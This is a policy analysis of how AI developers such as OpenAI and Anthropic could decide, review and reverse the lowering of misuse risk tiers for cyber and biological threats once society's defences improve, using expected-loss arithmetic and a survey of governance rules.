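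OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, its most capable cyber model. The public version, which it began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) says that models like Astra should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, but it sets no target for how many they must fix. The steps it lists are isolated testing environments, monitoring, protection of the model weights and outside testing.

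A patching target has drawbacks. Neither company controls when a hospital updates its computers, so one slow hospital could delay access for everyone. The target would also cover only the flaws found so far, and the next model may find more. Without any measure of patching, however, a limited release guarantees defenders some time but does not show whether they used it to patch.

Both companies have so far widened access while keeping classifiers in place, so neither case shows what happens when a developer removes its safeguards because society's defences have improved enough.

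### Moves in the other direction

The clearest recent change of tier was upward. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated no higher than High. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 after more testing.

When OpenAI could not rule out the higher level for Astra, it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's actions in training and evaluation. A developer that applied the same caution to a downgrade would keep the higher tier until it could rule out that the threat still belonged there.

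Raising a tier can also expose gaps in what the tier requires. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra. This may have complied with the framework, because the company had not yet concluded that the model was Critical. But OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it later rated Astra Critical under the existing version.

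Other developers have added tiers too. Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. These additions make the period harder to describe as a general retreat. Developers have tended to add protection where they measured more dangerous capabilities, and to narrow it where a threat was hard to measure, fell outside their definitions or caused many false alarms.

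OpenAI has promised to rewrite its safety framework, which could change the rules for both raising and lowering a tier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on August 18, after the Astra findings and the Hugging Face attack. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. The new version had apparently not appeared nearly three months later. The entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include a new cyber model, an updated specification for model behaviour and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework.

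The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force. It says OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, but it sets no test for relaxing a category because defences have improved. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the policy's standard for safeguards "super vague". Under that standard, OpenAI can also require less in practice without editing the policy.

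OpenAI has since published a general principle for relaxing limits, but it concerns human control over superintelligent systems rather than misuse. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far the intelligence of future AI systems may exceed that of people. The limits could change as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable themselves. The second condition is a little like asking whether society's defences have improved, because it is about the world outside the model. OpenAI has not said that it would apply the principle to biological or cyber misuse.

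## Deciding, reviewing and reversing a downgrade

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy has a test for when improved defences justify lowering a tier, so a developer has to judge whether it would be worse to lower it too early or too late. If the developer acts too early and the defences fail, people suffer attacks that the safeguards would have stopped. Waiting too long leaves scientists and security teams without help that would have done more good than harm.

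### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that the defences hold. L is the extra loss to expect if the developer lowers the tier and the defences fail, and C is the cost of keeping the restrictions, in blocked research and weaker defence. Lowering the tier has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, while keeping it costs C. The developer should therefore lower the tier only if:

p > 1 − C/L

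In an invented example, waiting costs $2 billion (C) and lowering the tier when the defences are inadequate loses $50 billion (L). The developer should then lower the tier only if the probability that the defences are adequate (p) exceeds 0.96. A developer that is 90% confident should wait, because lowering the tier has an expected loss of $5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion cost of waiting.

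C and L have to cover the same period. Otherwise, if the restrictions cost $2 billion a year, someone arguing for a lower tier could compare five years of costs ($10 billion) with a single year's risk and get a bar of 0.8.

The bar also falls if the developer can catch a failure and reverse the decision. Suppose the $50 billion builds up evenly over five years, as losses from cybercrime might. A developer that notices the failure and restores its safeguards within one year limits the loss to $10 billion, so the bar is 0.8. If it takes two years, the loss is $20 billion and the bar is 0.9.

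Reversal helps much less when one attack causes most of the loss. If someone starts an epidemic the day after a downgrade, restoring the safeguards a week later may prevent another attack but does nothing about the first. The lower bar therefore suits most cybercrime better than it suits pandemics.

A developer can't recall published weights, so releasing them removes the option of reversal. L stays at $50 billion and the bar at 0.96. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that a developer that keeps its weights private controls every point of access and can add several layers of protection, whereas open-weight models are hard to safeguard. He expects most threats of mass-casualty terrorism with AI to come from open-weight models and from private models with poor safeguards.

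At p = 0.9, a developer could therefore be justified in relaxing a classifier on its own servers but not in publishing the same model's weights.

### Evidence that the defences will hold

Nobody can measure p directly, but a good test can change it a lot. Suppose a developer starts with p = 0.9 and health services then hold an exercise to deliver a drug across a city. Adequate defences always pass, and inadequate ones pass 20% of the time. After a pass:

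p = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.978

That is enough to meet the threshold of 0.96. If inadequate defences would pass half the time, a pass raises p only to 0.947, and the developer should still wait. The decision therefore depends on how often the exercise would expose inadequate defences, which organisers seldom report.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | People can deliver the remedy in time | Staff often know the date, and a drill is smaller than an attack |
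| Measured patch or vaccine coverage | The remedy has reached most of the people or machines at risk | An average hides unprotected groups, and a new flaw or strain can make the figure irrelevant |
| Red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers | Skilled people failed to get past the defences | Testers have limited time and must obey the law |
| Incident data | The defences work against real attackers | Catastrophic attacks are rare, and past attackers had weaker AI |
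| Expert elicitation, a structured survey of specialists | There is an informed estimate where data are missing | Experts may share the same mistaken assumptions |

Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. A second exercise like the one above, with an independent 20% chance of passing inadequate defences, would raise p to more than 0.99. But if both exercises used the same announced date and the same well-prepared hospital, the second might add almost no evidence.

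Expert elicitation is the weakest support for a bar this high, because experts would have to distinguish a 5% chance of failure from a 3% chance. Weather forecasters can learn to do this because they see the result every day, but experts on biological attacks almost never find out whether they were right. Elicitation is more useful for finding out why experts disagree, since the reasons may include something an exercise could test.

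When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a higher tier, automated tests can help rule the tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. The company then considers evidence that takes more resources to gather, such as expert red-teaming, consultations and third-party evaluations. A developer could organise a downgrade in a similar way. A report of a new vaccine would be enough to open a review, but the developer would need coverage figures and exercises to finish it.

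### A stricter test for going down

A safety buffer also stops a threat from moving back and forth between tiers. Suppose the higher tier starts at 500 expected deaths a year, and the estimates for four successive years are 520, 480, 510 and 490. The threat would change tier every year although the danger had hardly changed. If it moved up at 500 but moved down only below 300, it would stay in the higher tier after the first year.

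The burden of proof can also differ between raising and lowering a tier. OpenAI treats doubt as enough reason to move a model up. If doubt were also enough to move a model down, a developer with poor evidence could justify either decision.

A reasonable objection to this asymmetry is that adding a margin means counting the same caution twice. The bar of 0.96 is high because L is 25 times C, so the formula already accounts for the greater harm of lowering a tier too early. Adding a further margin for many threats would produce tiers that only ever go up.

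The objection would succeed if estimates of p were unbiased. But the people who make them may work for a company that wants the downgrade, and for rare attacks nobody can check how accurate their past estimates were. If such estimates tend to be 0.03 too high, a developer should require an estimate of 0.99 to be confident that the true figure is above 0.96. This margin corrects for an error in the evidence, so the developer should state its size and reduce it when better evidence arrives.

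### Relaxing in steps

A developer can give some users access before others. In the example, suppose vetted researchers bear 40% of the cost of the restrictions, or $0.8 billion. Few attackers would pass the checks, so giving these researchers access accounts for only 2% of the possible loss, or $1 billion. The bar for vetted access is 1 − 0.8/1 = 0.2.

For everyone else, the remaining cost is $1.2 billion and the remaining loss is $49 billion, which puts the bar at about 0.976. At p = 0.97, a developer that treated all users as one group would clear the combined bar of 0.96 and open the model to everybody. If it considered the groups separately, it would admit the vetted researchers and keep the restrictions for the public. Admitting the researchers provides most of the benefit available at little risk, and once they have access, the case for opening the model to the public is weaker.

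Lowering the tier in steps also gives the developer time to watch for problems, but a period without incidents is informative only about harms that happen often. Six months is long enough to see a rise in automated fraud. But if attackers attempt a biological attack once every ten years on average, there is a 95% chance of no attempt in any given six months, whether or not the defences work. For biological attacks, the developer therefore needs to decide beforehand what evidence, other than the absence of an attack, would justify the next step.

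### Triggers for going back up

A re-escalation trigger is an event or measurement, chosen in advance, that returns a threat to its higher tier. Panjabi, whose White House team used such a trigger for bird flu, argues that AI policy lacks them. He cites Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks in 2026, and says nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen once it was crossed.

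Panjabi proposes watching for three developments:

- someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement;
- someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory;
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires.

He deliberately leaves out a model's answer to a dangerous question. All three developments would suggest that AI was weakening the barrier between knowing how to do something and being able to do it in a laboratory. A biological downgrade would probably rely on that barrier.

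He pairs them with independent testing before release, tools for tracing AI-generated designs, and wider screening. Several of these have to be in place before anyone could notice the trigger, so they work better as conditions for a downgrade than as responses to a failed one. A response would have to restore particular safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to returning its cyber classifier to the earlier setting within 48 hours if fewer than 70% of hospitals install critical patches within two weeks.

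That trigger also needs protection against false alarms. If random variation pushes the monthly figure below 70% one month in 20, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Requiring two bad months in a row cuts the chance to under 3%, assuming the months are independent, but delays the response to a real failure by a month. That delay may be acceptable for slow-moving figures such as patch coverage, but a single confirmed attack should be enough to trigger a response.

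Stelling and colleagues recommend that such commitments pair each measure of risk with a measure of how well the controls work, so that when risk reaches a stated level, the controls must meet a corresponding one. For a downgrade, the developer would track society's defences as one of the controls. If vaccine coverage fell below the figure that justified the lower tier, the developer's own safeguards would have to make up the difference.

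OpenAI already does part of this. When it accepts the risk from a model under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. It doesn't promise to restore a particular safeguard when one of those conditions occurs, but the list would be a natural place for such a promise.

How quickly a downgrade can be reviewed or reversed depends on information reaching the right people. California's current rules give developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and a panel of experts has recommended shortening that to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Gomez, Ball and colleagues found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and proposed a common set in *Designing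 escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Without common criteria, an attack in one country might not trigger a review in another where the same model is available under the same lowered tier.

### Whether a downgrade should expire

If a downgrade has an expiry date, the threat returns to its higher tier unless someone renews the downgrade. The main argument for an expiry date is that confidence in a defence declines when nobody checks it. Suppose a developer lowers a tier at p = 0.98, and each year there is a 3% chance that the defences stop working without anyone noticing. Without new evidence, p falls below the bar of 0.96 after about eight months and reaches 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.951 after a year.

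Having a downgrade expire also means that the developer must show the defences still work, rather than people who think the danger has returned having to collect evidence and persuade the developer to reverse its decision. This is fairer when the developer has the data and benefits from the lower tier.

The case against automatic expiry is that it can restore restrictions just because a review is late. Official reviews often are, and the US review that removed *Brucella* from its list was almost three years late. If a renewal runs three months late and the restrictions cost $2 billion a year, the lapse costs $0.5 billion even though the defences are sound. Researchers might also be reluctant to start a three-year project with a tool they could lose in eight months. Reviewers who know that a lapse would cause disruption may start renewing every downgrade without looking closely, in which case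 the expiry date provides little protection.

Based on the worked figures, expiry dates seem worth using only for some threats. If the developer can catch and reverse a failure, the bar is 0.8, and p takes more than six years to fall to it from 0.98. A fixed expiry date then adds little, provided that monitoring would catch the failure. Expiry is most valuable for threats where a failure would be sudden and very harmful but the developer still controls access. It has no effect on models whose weights have been published.

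A softer expiry would reduce the harm from delay. Full testing and monitoring could resume on the expiry date, while vetted users kept their access for another three months. The developer could also tie the date to the defence, so that a downgrade based on a vaccine stockpile expired when the doses did.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

For now, developers make these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. The group and several executives can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department oversees those changes. OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days of the update. Outsiders might therefore learn about a lower tier up to a month after it takes effect.

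At Anthropic, who can approve a downgrade depends on whether it changes a threshold or a safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, can propose a change to a threshold, but the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy as a result, so they can change many safeguards without a board vote. They cannot reduce protections against known chemical and biological weapons, because the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining those protections.

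Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it departs from the safeguards described in a report, it promises to track noteworthy changes, generally disclose them in the next report, and try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This schedule would fit the eight-month expiry in the example. But the disclosure can come months after the change, which is too late to object to anything irreversible.

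The policy requires outside review of these reports in fewer cases than its general aim suggests. Anthropic must arrange a review if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Lowering a biological safeguard would not by itself require a review. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. For downgrades, it would be more useful to require that no reduction in safeguards take effect until reviewers have commented.

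Both companies document their procedures unusually well. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median among the twelve companies was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and in most of the frameworks it is not clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

### What the law requires developers to review

The European code of practice and California's SB 53 both lead developers to review their work regularly, but the reviews cover different things. Under the code as OpenAI applies it, the company must update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risk has been "materially undermined". It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

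OpenAI won't consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. That exception is a problem for downgrades based on outside defences. If a vaccine stockpile expires, the model's capabilities don't change, so OpenAI could skip the update. The general duty would still apply, but only once OpenAI had grounds to believe that the stockpile mattered and had expired.

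OpenAI reviews its framework document at least every 12 months to meet both sets of rules, and considers whether it is still adequate given new laws, capabilities, safeguards and incidents. The review could lead OpenAI to reconsider a tier, but doesn't require it to re-examine the evidence for each one. A developer with a well-written framework could therefore pass the review while relying on an outdated estimate of vaccine coverage.

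SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that formally lowers a tier changes the standard it has to meet, so the fine is more likely to deter it from quietly ignoring a safeguard than from removing the requirement. Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of the emerging rules. These audits could confirm that a company followed its downgrade procedure without confirming that the downgrade was wise.

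Caputo and colleagues recommend scheduling reviews by stages in a model's life instead of by the calendar. A developer would classify each system at defined points, starting before the main training run, with forecasts of its abilities, and continuing after release. At each point the tier would determine the mitigations, and some mitigations could move the system into a lower tier. This schedule would catch a model that becomes more dangerous between annual reviews but miss a defence that weakens while the model stays the same, so a developer would also need dates or triggers for reviewing the defences.

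### Whether someone else should decide

Developers have a reason to set the bar too low, because they bear much of C through lost sales, while the public bears most of L. If a company counts the whole $2 billion cost of the restrictions but only a tenth of the possible loss, its bar is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 instead of 0.96. Regulators can set the bar too high. An official who expects blame for an attack but little credit for research might count all of L but only a quarter of C, which gives a bar of 0.99.

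Outside auditors are one way to correct developers' bias, but they depend on the companies too. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. California's panel recommends that the state license auditors and suggests that officials might assign them to companies. Anthropic's policy addresses the same problem by excluding reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval.

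The panel's non-binding recommendations would also let California order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, a power the state doesn't have now. Under the plan described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, and officials would withdraw it once the imminent danger had passed. They would then investigate and update their safety guidance. Putting protection before legal argument is sensible in an emergency. But the end of an imminent danger is too weak a test for lowering a tier, because tiers also cover attacks that nobody has started to plan.

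The federal government has even less control over a downgrade. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Under a bill introduced in November, the National Security Agency would review powerful models before their first release and after "substantial modifications". That might not cover a downgrade, depending on how the term is defined, because a company can switch off a separate classifier without modifying the model. The bill would also let the company go ahead if the government missed its deadline, normally 30 days. For a downgrade, it would be safer to keep the existing safeguards in place until the review was complete, even if the deadline had passed.

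*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have the government, rather than companies, define risk tiers. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set a common scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

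Involving the health agencies would help with downgrades, because they know more than an AI company about vaccine stocks and hospital capacity. Caputo and colleagues similarly want government AI institutes to supply information about the wider risk environment. A common scale would also prevent a company from changing its definition of danger to suit a release. But the proposal has no procedure for lowering a hazard level, and it leaves unclear whether a level describes the model alone or the model in a world with particular defences. If it describes the model alone, a better vaccine could never lower the level, and the agencies would have to relax the safeguards required at that level instead.
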